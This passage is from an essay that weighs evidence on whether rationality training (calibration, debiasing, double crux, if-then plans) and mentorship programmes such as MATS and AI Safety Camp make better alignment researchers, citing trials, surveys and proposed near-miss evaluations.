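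*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to no training or to one of two courses, each about 45 minutes long. The probability course taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more ways the future could go. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in teams. All the volunteers had a degree and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, so their education was similar to that of people who go to CFAR workshops.

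The team scored forecasts with the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes. On a yes-or-no question it equals 2(p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is twice the simpler version of the score. It runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.02, and one who gave it 75% scores 0.125.

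| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if such events happen 75% of the time | Average if they happen 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.225 |

The bolder forecaster scores better when the event happens, but much worse when it doesn't. Over many questions, each forecaster gets the best score by stating the probability they actually believe.

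Probability training improved forecasts. In the first year, untrained people who worked alone had an average Brier score of 0.40 (lower is better) on forecasts they made in the middle weeks of a question, while those who had taken the probability course averaged 0.36. The difference is equivalent to always giving the outcome that occurred a 58% chance instead of 55%. Working in a team helped more, as untrained people in teams averaged 0.33. In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams, which averaged 0.19.

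In each of the four years that the project trained forecasters, those who took the course and worked alone beat those who worked alone without it, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. These gains equal about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations across forecasters, which is impressive for less than an hour of teaching. The trained group was ahead from the start of the first year, so the course helped people before they had months of practice.

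These results call for a little caution, because the four-year figures count only people who answered more than 30 questions, and the course may have affected who kept going. The control group also got no course, so some of the trained forecasters' advantage could have come from feeling better prepared. Extra effort is a less likely explanation, because in the fourth year trained forecasters reported spending slightly less time on the task than the others (3.7 hours a week against 4.1).

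CFAR's 2015 study of its workshops found no change in calibration, but it would probably have missed a gain of 0.3 standard deviations.

In the fourth year the project also asked trained forecasters which of the course's principles they had used for each forecast. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past events were more accurate, while the course's section on political science didn't seem to help. People chose which principles to apply, so this is only a correlation. Before starting a project, a researcher could similarly ask how many of the last ten attempts with the same method had produced anything within six months. In CFAR's 2015 study, participants reported no significant improvement in looking up similar projects.

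### Debiasing

Forecasters who are accurate on average can still make predictable mistakes. Much of the research on teaching people to think has tried to remove such biases one at a time. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants for their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They could combine 41 of the studies, and estimated an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The true average may be smaller, because they judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods and saw some signs that successful trials were more likely to be published.

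Swaryandini told EducationHQ, in *National curriculum's omission of cognitive biases a surprising oversight*, that overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce. Representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, was among the harder biases to reduce. This is mildly good news for calibration training, which mainly tries to correct overconfidence.

IARPA also paid for debiasing experiments. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to play a detective game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. The game gave players feedback on their own mistakes and made them practise, while the video explained biases and suggested remedies. The first experiment covered three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. The second covered three others,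 including anchoring.

Of the 243 people who completed the first laboratory session, 196 took another test eight weeks later. Overall bias scores were still 35% lower than before training among those who had played the game, and 20% lower among those who had watched the video. In the second experiment, 192 of 238 people took a test after 12 weeks, and the reductions were 24% for the game and 19% for the video.

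Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. The researchers used different questions each time, but people can still learn what a test measures. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. In the first experiment, people who had just watched the video were better at recognising biases and telling them apart, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with 59 for those who had played the game. Yet the players showed less bias themselves, so learning to recognise a bias is evidently different from learning to avoid it. The game also took twice as long as the video, so it's unclear how much of its advantage came from practice and feedback.

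All of these people knew they were taking a test of bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested what would happen without that reminder. They offered the first detective game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. Before or after playing, each student worked through a business case in an ordinary class, with no hint that the two were connected.

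The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the prize money favour racing. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and seems inconclusive. A second shows the races without failures, and anyone who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. A student who has already decided to race has little reason to study the second graph.

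Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. The researchers found no significant difference between students who had played 11 days earlier and those who had played six or seven weeks earlier. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave the relative reduction as 29%, but it now gives 19%, which matches the 13.4-point drop from 72.2%.

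Students chose their own training sessions rather than being randomly assigned, so keener or more careful students may have signed up for earlier ones. Trained students scored higher on a short test of willingness to question intuitive answers, though training could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues found much the same result when they left out the 22 untrained students who had signed up for a session but never came. They also compared only students who had played within three days of the case, before or after, because people who chose similar dates should be more alike. The gap grew, to 48% against 73%. This is fairly reassuring, though the comparison included only 94 students. A PsyPost article on the study, *Rewiring decision making*, warns that it is a single field experiment and that other researchers need to repeat it elsewhere.

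The result is still one of the more encouraging for CFAR, because the students applied what they had learned to an unfamiliar problem without being prompted. But most of the trained students got the case wrong.

Debiasing training may help professionals as much as students, even though professionals have had years to correct their mistakes. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-minute session on 71 analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and on 118 master's students. The session used the same racing case as a teaching exercise. The analysts started with less confirmation bias than the students, even on questions outside their field, but both groups improved by similar amounts. The second test came straight after the session, so the gain could have faded within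 a week, and there was no untrained group for comparison.

A longer course may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared students in a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes (397 students in total). The teachers first got students to commit to a simple rule in an easy case, using a slogan such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls." For the rest of the semester, they set problems where the same rule applied but was harder to spot, and reminded students who missed it that they had agreed to it.

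Trained students did better on four of the five rules: don't infer causes from correlations alone, expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, ignore costs you can't recover, and compare an option with its best alternative. The differences exceeded 0.8 standard deviations and remained 16 months after the class ended, on questions the students hadn't seen before. The exception was the rule against the gambler's fallacy (expecting luck to even out). Students chose their own classes, so selection could explain part of the gap, although Bishop and colleagues also tested everyone at the start of the semester.

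The last two of those four rules matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to give up on a research project. But the students practiced for months, with old rules mixed in among new ones. A four-day workshop can introduce such rules, but it is too short for people to repeatedly fail to notice when they apply and be reminded, as they could over a semester.

### Disagreement

Double crux has had much less testing than calibration or debiasing. CFAR wrote in its guide, *Double Crux*, that the technique "has yet to receive formal study".

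CFAR once ran an informal comparison at a workshop. Two instructors taught half the participants double crux in the usual way, while another talked to the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one looks like. The double crux group later did noticeably better at resolving disagreements. The instructor who taught the second group thought it had lacked a push to turn vague disputes into something people could check. That lesson is sensible, but the two groups had different teachers, and CFAR's own staff judged the results. One of double crux's developers has said that most of the complete successes they could remember were between CFAR staff, who knew the technique unusually well.

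A LessWrong user proposed a much better test in *Testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques*. Strangers would answer multiple-choice questions and give a probability for each answer. The organiser would pair people who disagreed and randomly assign the pairs to three groups. One group would get no advice, one general advice about useful conversations, and one a short online course in double crux. Each pair would talk for at least half an hour, then state their probabilities again, and earn more money the closer they got to the truth.

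The proposal includes a second control group because any coaching might help people talk to each other. Raters would also read the conversations and judge whether participants had used double crux. If participants hadn't used it, a disappointing result would count against the online course, not the technique.

The plan also separates learning from agreement. It measures learning in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which a person's odds on the right answer change. Someone who goes from 20% to 50% moves from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds and gains 2 bits. If their partner goes from 90% to 50%, the partner moves from odds of 9 to 1 to even odds and loses about 3.2 bits. Anyone who judged double crux by how often it ended an argument would count this as a success, because the pair now agree, even though together they know about 1.2 bits less than when they started.

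The pilot would have had at least 30 people in each group, only enough to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. No results seem to have followed.

The nearest thing to a test on AI risk itself came from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit where Tetlock also works. It used adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with clashing theories design studies together to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). In April and May 2023, FRI brought together people who had disagreed sharply about AI in an earlier tournament or held similarly opposed views. According to FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the 22 participants were a mix of experts in the field and generalist forecasters.

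The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them at length, and looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. This is close to double crux, though nobody taught them CFAR's version. Neither side's views changed much. When each concerned participant was paired with a sceptic, the two estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. The most informative question they found was whether an AI evaluator would report before 2030 that a model had highly dangerous abilities. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

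The answer to a question can change both sides' forecasts and still leave most of their disagreement in place. In a hypothetical example, a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25%, and would say 30% if evaluators found such abilities and 20% if they didn't. A sceptic puts it at 1%, and would say 3% or 0.8%. The gap between them starts at 24 points. It would grow to 27 points if evaluators found the abilities and shrink to about 19 if they didn't.

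*Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (Vox, 2024) reported that the remaining disagreements were mostly about the longer-term future and which side had the burden of proof. No experiment run this year could settle those. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

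The project had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a structured search for cruxes works better than ordinary conversation. The lack of movement also doesn't prove that the method failed, because one side may have been right not to change its view. But it does make double crux look less promising for settling which problem to work on. If two researchers disagree about that because they disagree about AI risk as a whole, they may find a real crux and still have to wait decades for the answer. The technique should work better on smaller disputes, such as whether a particular tool will find a planted flaw within a week.

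### Plans and habits

The trigger-action plan probably has the most experimental support of any CFAR technique, because it closely resembles the implementation intentions that psychologists have tested since the 1990s. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that people who made if-then plans did better at reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. That is larger than any gain in CFAR's 2015 study.

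These experiments mostly involved goals that people had already chosen, and if-then plans help people start or keep working toward such goals. A researcher can plan to rerun an experiment whenever a result surprises them, because they will notice being surprised. It is harder to plan for having picked the wrong problem, because no particular event marks it. If-then plans could therefore make a researcher more productive without improving their choice of problems.

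CFAR's broader practice of debugging is harder to assess because it combines several techniques, and a trial of if-then plans covers only one of them.

### From one kind of problem to another

The older evidence on transfer, which is what psychologists call carrying a skill over to new problems, is mostly discouraging. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Philosophers with training in logic give different answers to similar moral dilemmas, much as other academics do. Doctors, like patients, favor a treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though both give the same information. But long courses in statistics, and graduate training in fields such as psychology and medicine, seem to make people reason more statistically about everyday problems.

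Morewedge's detective game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and eight weeks later they had also improved on three forms it hadn't covered. This transfer was modest, since players were still answering questions on a test of bias.

*Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation in Higher Education Students*, a conference paper from April 2026, tests skills closer to those researchers use. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 149 students took a short computer course in either rational thinking, with eight practice tasks and detailed feedback, or reading strategies. A week later, the students trained in rational thinking had gained 0.46 standard deviations more than the others on a test of rational thinking. On a separate test of judging arguments, the difference between the groups was zero. Early results from a second experiment, with 108 students, were similar.

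Before the course, students who were better at rational thinking were also better at judging arguments, with a correlation of 0.30. Even if rational thinking directly caused all of that correlation, a gain of 0.46 standard deviations in that skill would have raised argument scores by only about 0.14 standard deviations (0.46 × 0.30). The first experiment had a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size, but it does make a large transfer effect unlikely.

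The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a workshop produces the average debiasing gain of 0.26, and skill at avoiding biases correlates at 0.30 with research quality. The workshop could then be expected to improve research quality by at most about 0.08 through debiasing. By the formula n ≈ 16/d², a trial would need roughly 2,600 people in each group to detect that gain.

*Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention* (Stoycheff, Baruh and Cemalcılar, 2026) reports a randomised trial in universities. After watching a short video, teachers were less biased on later, unrelated tasks, but students were not. If this result holds up, people with more experience may be better at seeing where a general lesson applies, which would favour teaching established researchers over newcomers.

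The table orders the main training studies by how much their tests resemble choosing a research problem, closest first. Tests rank higher if people had to find the relevant information themselves, faced real uncertainty, or got no hint about which lesson to apply.

| Study | Test | Training | Compared with | Longest delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues | Predicting real events | 45 minutes | No training (random) | Most of a year | Scores about 10% better in the first year |
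| Sellier and colleagues | A business case with a hidden trap | 80–100 minutes | Students not yet trained (not random) | 7 weeks | 59% chose wrongly, against 72% |
| *Rational Thinking and Argument Evaluation* | Judging arguments | A short computer course | A reading course | 1 week | No difference |
| Bishop and colleagues | New problems on five reasoning rules | One semester | Other philosophy classes (not random) | 16 months | Large gains on four rules |
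| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | Confirmation bias questions | 40 minutes | The same people beforehand | Same session | Fewer biased answers |
| Morewedge and colleagues | Bias questionnaires | A game of about an hour | A half-hour video (random) | 12 weeks | Both improved, players usually more |

The largest gains are in the lower half, where the tests are most like the lessons. Some of that may be because those studies also had weaker comparison groups or, in Bishop's class, far more teaching time. But we would also expect this pattern if people learn a way of answering one type of question and only part of it carries over to other types.

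Even the forecasting tournament differs substantially from alignment research. IARPA supplied the questions, and the answers were known within a few months. A researcher has to come up with the question, decide whether it matters, and guess whether anyone can answer it. The forecasters' training could plausibly help with the last of these, but none of the studies tested the first two.

The studies suggest that a better course would center on practice with feedback, which seems to work better than explanation. The effects of a semester of such practice can last for more than a year. Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, has been trying to build rationality training around this kind of practice since 2023, partly with alignment researchers in mind. In one exercise, people work through puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* and state how sure they are of each answer before looking it up.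 In another, they plan their whole solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move, then find out within minutes where the plan fails.

These exercises are deliberately confusing at first, so people have to work out how to approach a problem as well as how to solve it. This makes the exercises a little more like research than a questionnaire about biases is. But Arnold doesn't seem to have published a comparison between people who did the exercises and similar people who didn't. People who improve at physics puzzles may also have learned only how those puzzles work. A fairer test would give both groups a task the exercises hadn't covered. For example, it could show them descriptions of alignment experiments whose results the organisers already knew, and ask which were worth running.

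## Mentorship and technical training compared

Most scientists learn to do research by working for another scientist. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that an apprentice who watches a master at work picks up rules the master couldn't put into words. On this view, a newcomer to alignment should work for a good alignment researcher, and will develop sound judgment by doing so. Others, like the commenter who told Salamon that knowledge of AI matters more than general thinking skill, would have newcomers start by studying machine learning.

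The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates for *Scientific Elite* (1977). Of the 92 who had done their prizewinning work in the United States by 1972, 48 had worked under an older laureate. They mostly said these teachers had taught them less about their subject than about how to think, which problems were important, and how good a solution had to be. If they were right, an apprenticeship is a kind of rationality training, in which an expert corrects the student's judgment on real problems for years.

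Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, has had both rationality training and research mentorship. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Nanda describes attending ESPR, a summer camp associated with CFAR, at 17 or 18 and absorbing ideas about ambition and clearer thinking. Years later, at Anthropic, Nanda had "a fantastic mentor in Chris Olah" and found that research on the inner workings of neural networks was a great fit. Nanda therefore credits the camp with a general outlook and links the mentor to a specific line of research. But Nanda also lists a university group, a careers call and three internships, and can't know what would have happened without any one of these influences.

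### Mentors and the students they choose

Ambitious students look for the best teachers, and the best teachers choose among them. Future laureates might therefore have ended up in the same laboratories even if the teaching there had no effect. Several studies have tried to separate the effect of this selection from the effect of teaching.

In 1933 the Nazi government began to expel Jewish and politically unwelcome professors, and some German mathematics departments lost their best people while others lost nobody. *Quality Matters* (2010), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, compares what happened to doctoral students in these departments. When the quality of a department's professors was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. The students hadn't chosen to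 lose their teachers, so selection can't easily explain the difference. However, Waldinger measured the quality of whole departments, and a student who loses a famous professor also loses an influential reference.

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of nearly 40,000 scientists to compare students whose mentors had similar reputations, though only some of the mentors later won a major prize. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes, join the National Academy of Sciences or become scientific stars. They did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote few papers with them, so they were probably learning how to work more than what to work on. Selection may still explain part of the difference, because a perceptive student might have spotted the better of two mentors whose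 records looked the same.

The best evidence comes from a two-day mentoring workshop that American economists ran for women who were assistant professors. It had more applicants than places, so they assigned the places by lottery. Small groups working in similar areas discussed one another's research with senior economists. Blau, Currie and colleagues reported in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (2010) that after five years, members of the first cohort averaged three more publications than the applicants who had lost the lottery, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. The three-year estimates, which included a second cohort, were smaller, so the five-year figures may be too high. But a later follow-up found that participants were more likely to have tenure at a leading department.

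This supports CFAR in one respect, because it shows that a course shorter than a CFAR workshop can change research careers. But the economists got comments on their own papers from experts in their field, along with advice on publishing and tenure. A participant at a mainline CFAR workshop might practise goal factoring with a stranger who knows nothing about her research.

### What the AI safety programmes report

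MATS is a fellowship in which newcomers spend about ten weeks on a research project under an experienced AI safety researcher. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, who had finished between a few months and about two years earlier. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only 46% of the alumni replied, so the share of all alumni working on alignment could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others did, to about 90%, if all of them did. Kidd, MATS's co-leader, later reported that 80% of those who took part before 2025 work on AI safety, so the survey's total of 78% was probably close to the true share.

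The alumni's opinions about how much MATS contributed are less impressive. Although 78% thought one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, only 8% said MATS had made it "much higher" in quality. MATS is built around mentors, but 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The mentors who helped least generally had little time or experience.

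MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. More respondents credited the program with increasing their research or technical skill (32 people) than with any other benefit, but 30 cited a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, and 21 a mentor's reference. Those three benefits help a person get hired but don't necessarily make them better at research. MATS's analysts advise treating the survey as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

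Publications are easier to check. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of 42 fellows in one cohort had published at least one paper after about two years, compared with 12 of 87 in a more recent cohort after about six months. The newer fellows may be just as good, since research takes time to publish. Among fellows whose last cohort was apparently an extension, 31 of 33 had published. They had more time with a mentor, but they had also been selected to stay.

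ARENA runs an intensive machine learning course that teaches the engineering side of alignment research to about 30 people at a time. It publishes reports on its results and their limitations, but no comparison with similar people who didn't attend. Technical courses also introduce people to each other. Max Nadeau, who now funds technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, became a teaching assistant at a machine learning bootcamp run by the research organisation Redwood. That led to an internship there and, indirectly, to his current job. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of 329 people, seven named Redwood's bootcamps among the four biggest influences on their careers, and another seven named ESPR. Six named MATS, which was new in the years the survey mostly covered. CFAR's workshops were not on the published list of common answers, but CFAR had held few of them since 2020.

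AI Safety Camp puts people into project teams that work with a research mentor, mostly part-time and online. Its organisers hired Arb Research to assess it. Arb's Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 participants from three camps, whether or not they had answered a survey. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project. Excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career direction. From this, Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

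The estimate may still be too high. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight may not have needed it. With only eight cases, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 4% to 15% by chance alone. Two of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp. But Holton, who did the investigation, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, and was surprised by how many there were. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents said that the camp had been pivotal. If nobody who ignored the survey would have said so, that is only 1.6% of all participants.

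The table puts these results next to CFAR's and the economists' lottery.

| Programme | What was counted | Result | Time since taking part | How people got in | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR, all alumni in 2017 | People whose expected impact had risen, according to staff | 159 of 894 (18%) | Up to 5 years | Interview, and most paid | None |
| AIRCS (CFAR and MIRI), 2019 | Jobs and internships in technical safety research | 12 people, 9 of them partly because of the workshops | Up to 2 years | Organisers recruited for technical skill and style of thinking | None |
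| AI Safety Camp (Holton and Yagudin) | People who plausibly moved into AI safety research | 8 of 101 (8%) | About 2 to 4 years | Application | None |
| MATS, 2024 survey | People doing alignment work | 56 of 72 replies (78%), from about 157 alumni | A few months to 2 years | Competitive application | None |
| MATS, 2026 records, one cohort | People with at least one publication | 26 of 42 (62%) | About 2 years | Competitive application | None |
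| Economists' mentoring workshop | Publications per person | 3 more than the comparison group | 5 years | Lottery among applicants | Applicants who lost the lottery |

These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the programmes. CFAR's 18% covers much more than research, and many people went to its workshops with no thought of working on AI, whereas everyone who applies to MATS wants to. The 3.3-to-1 advantage CFAR reported for its own AI-focused programmes has the same weakness.

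### How much selection could explain

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme, and about 120 got offers. According to MATS (2026), half of an applicant's score for experimental research came from research skills, 35% from technical execution (mainly machine learning and software engineering), and 15% from soft skills. Many applicants also took a test of research taste, the ability to tell promising research from unpromising. Employers want the same things, so many of the 120 would probably have found good jobs even if they had not attended the programme.

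In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. Many people that motivated would presumably have found another way into alignment research.

MATS's records also show how hard it is to pick good researchers. In three cohorts, information from the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship to mentors' ratings. Coding ability could still matter, because nearly everyone who gets in codes well, and the few who don't presumably got in because they were unusually good at something else. Similarly, height may not predict success among professional basketball players, even though very few short people become professionals.

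Mentors' ratings can't show which abilities a fellowship improves. MATS asks mentors to judge fellows separately on things such as research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation. If a mentor likes a fellow's work, every score tends to be high. Mentors can also be poor judges of a fellow's prospects. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked them about 56 scholars, and they thought 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. Most of the scholars who stayed for an extension that spring hoped to join a leading AI company, but when MATS reviewed the results, it found no clear case of anyone with that goal achieving it. They may have needed more time.

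### What employers look for

MATS has twice asked AI safety organisations what sort of people they need. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues did 31 interviews, and in late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. In the second round, employers said the best evidence about an applicant came from having worked with them, or from the recommendation of a trusted colleague who had. They found publications and interviews much less informative. They needed to avoid bad hires because they had so few senior people to supervise newcomers.

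After a ten-week fellowship such as MATS, a well-known researcher can tell an employer how a fellow thinks, and the fellow gets a job that an equally able stranger would not. This reference is useful to both the employer and the fellow, but the fellow could get it without learning anything. A four-day CFAR workshop is too short to produce such a reference, so MATS would have a better placement rate even if both programs improved people's research equally.

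Research taste was perhaps the most essential and most elusive skill that employers wanted. Today they mostly want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, but they expect AI to take over much of that work. Most of the technical organisations thought that people who can start a new line of research would become more valuable within two years. Employers also said that experienced engineers get more from AI coding tools than beginners, because they notice when the AI has designed something badly.

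This supports one of CFAR's old arguments, that good judgment is scarce, but not CFAR's way of teaching it. The experienced engineers learned to recognise bad designs by building things for years. MATS also had an interest in the answers, since it promotes itself as a place where people get mentors, references and practice. Nobody seems to have checked how well employers' predictions from 2024 held up. When a reader asked, the interviewer's impression was that employers had been right about the general types of researcher needed, though the emphasis had shifted.

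Employers' shortage of supervisors also affects how much a new recruit is worth. According to Soares, before 2017 MIRI could hardly have replaced a researcher it lost. By contrast, Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026. If 50 capable people apply for a job, the fellowship that trained the successful applicant has mainly changed which of them got it. Improving the quality of research therefore matters more now than it did when CFAR was recruiting for MIRI, but it is the outcome that all these programmes measure worst.

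### The people who just missed

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined what 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and AI Safety Camp, had published. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) reports that none had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Funders have spent at least $70 million on such programmes. CFAR's 2017 survey was better than most of what the newer programmes have produced, because CFAR reported how many people had answered and warned about the survey's biases.

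Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed. If a programme scores applicants and accepts everyone above 70, those who scored 71 and 69 are probably about equally able, so the programme probably caused any large difference between them two years later. The programmes already have the scores, and anyone can look up where people work and what they have published. The comparison is fair because selection is noisy. When a senior researcher revisited earlier ratings of 60 junior researchers, the ratings typically changed by more than a point out of ten, and one of the two best performers had initially been rated "below average".

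Economists and sociologists have used this design to study research grants. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt found in *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018) that young Dutch scientists who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly lost. One reason was that the losers applied less often. Winning a place can help a career through confidence and reputation, so a near-miss study that counted only jobs would not show that fellows had become better researchers. Another Dutch study, *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, measures careers and research separately, tracking who left academia, how much people published, how often others cited them, and how many co-authors they had.

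The main obstacle is sample size. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in 2026. If it compared them with the 63 weakest fellows it accepted, the smallest difference it could reliably detect in the share who later work on AI safety would be about 25 percentage points. With four cohorts of that size, it could detect a difference of about 12 points. Some of the comparison group would also try again and eventually join the programme or a similar one. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2,200 applicants had applied before.

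An organiser from another programme, ML4Good, objected that most of a cohort's impact comes from its best two or three people, who would never be close to the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, because a top applicant might have found a job anyway but done much better research with a particular mentor. The near-miss study would not detect that improvement. ML4Good has since published its own assessment and plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

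Kidd responded that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He opposed choosing fellows by lottery because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick the best people, and because results would take 6 to 18 months when there may be only a few years left. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, looking up past applicants wouldn't take a place from anyone. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but hadn't published its findings. Elsewhere he has described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better, which makes them a good comparison group.

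### Who chooses the problem

People apply to MATS to work with particular mentors, who already have research agendas. A fellow's research problem therefore depends largely on which mentors MATS accepts and which of them accepts the fellow. One alumnus said the most valuable part of the programme was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". A mentor could encourage imitation, as Salamon thinks CFAR did. But MATS has about 100 mentors, who disagree with one another, so it is less likely to push all its fellows in the same direction.

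Few people have tried to measure whether a programme leads to better choices of problem. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), staff estimated this effect for three events, including a competition to detect trojans, which are hidden flaws planted in an AI model. They counted work on trojans as 10 times as relevant as a standard safety topic, and the contestants' other work as a tenth as relevant. They assumed the average relevance of contestants' research would rise from 5.05 to 5.15 after the competition. If it rose to 5.25 instead, the benefit from that later research would double.

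The organisation admitted that this was "not a robust method", because the numbers came from asking people what they believed. It recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

### Cost, and doing both

In autumn 2026, MATS gave each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 over ten weeks, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop before 2020. AI Safety Camp expected to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, or $600 to $3,000 each.

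Holton and Yagudin estimate that 5 to 10% of participants become additional researchers, which puts the camp's cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. To match the upper figure, CFAR would have had to turn 13% of its participants into alignment researchers, and MATS would have to do so with every fellow. In 2017, CFAR placed only 43 of its 894 alumni (5%) in its categories for MIRI or a technical AI safety career path, although a few more worked at places such as DeepMind. Even if all 43 owed their careers to CFAR, the cost would be about $80,000 each. However, most participants paid for themselves, so donors spent much less.

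For someone who already does alignment research, time is the right measure, not cost per recruit. A workshop takes about 2% of a researcher's working year and MATS about 20%, but MATS fellows spend that time doing research, so most of it isn't lost. Mentors' time may matter more. Kidd says that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows, and teaching takes time from mentors' own work. A rationality instructor doesn't have to be a leading alignment researcher, so a workshop could be worthwhile even if it taught much less than a good mentor does.

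People can also do both, and MATS already combines them to some extent. It employs research managers who meet fellows regularly, one of whom, according to MATS, is a former productivity coach who emphasises "strategic clarity" and good habits. The research managers helped more during the extension programme, when mentors were less involved, which suggests they partly substitute for mentors as well as supplementing them. On a 10-point scale, scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort rated their research taste 1.35 points higher than before and the depth of their technical skills 1.53 points higher. They thought their judgment had improved nearly as much as their technical skill, though they may have misjudged where they started, as students in the useless study-skills course did.

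Olah has suggested exercises for developing research taste, including listing several research ideas and asking a mentor to score each one. A student who guesses the scores first gets a kind of calibration practice on real research questions that CFAR's classes seldom provided. Using the mentor's opinion in place of results that nobody can observe yet makes the feedback quick, but students also learn the mentor's mistakes.

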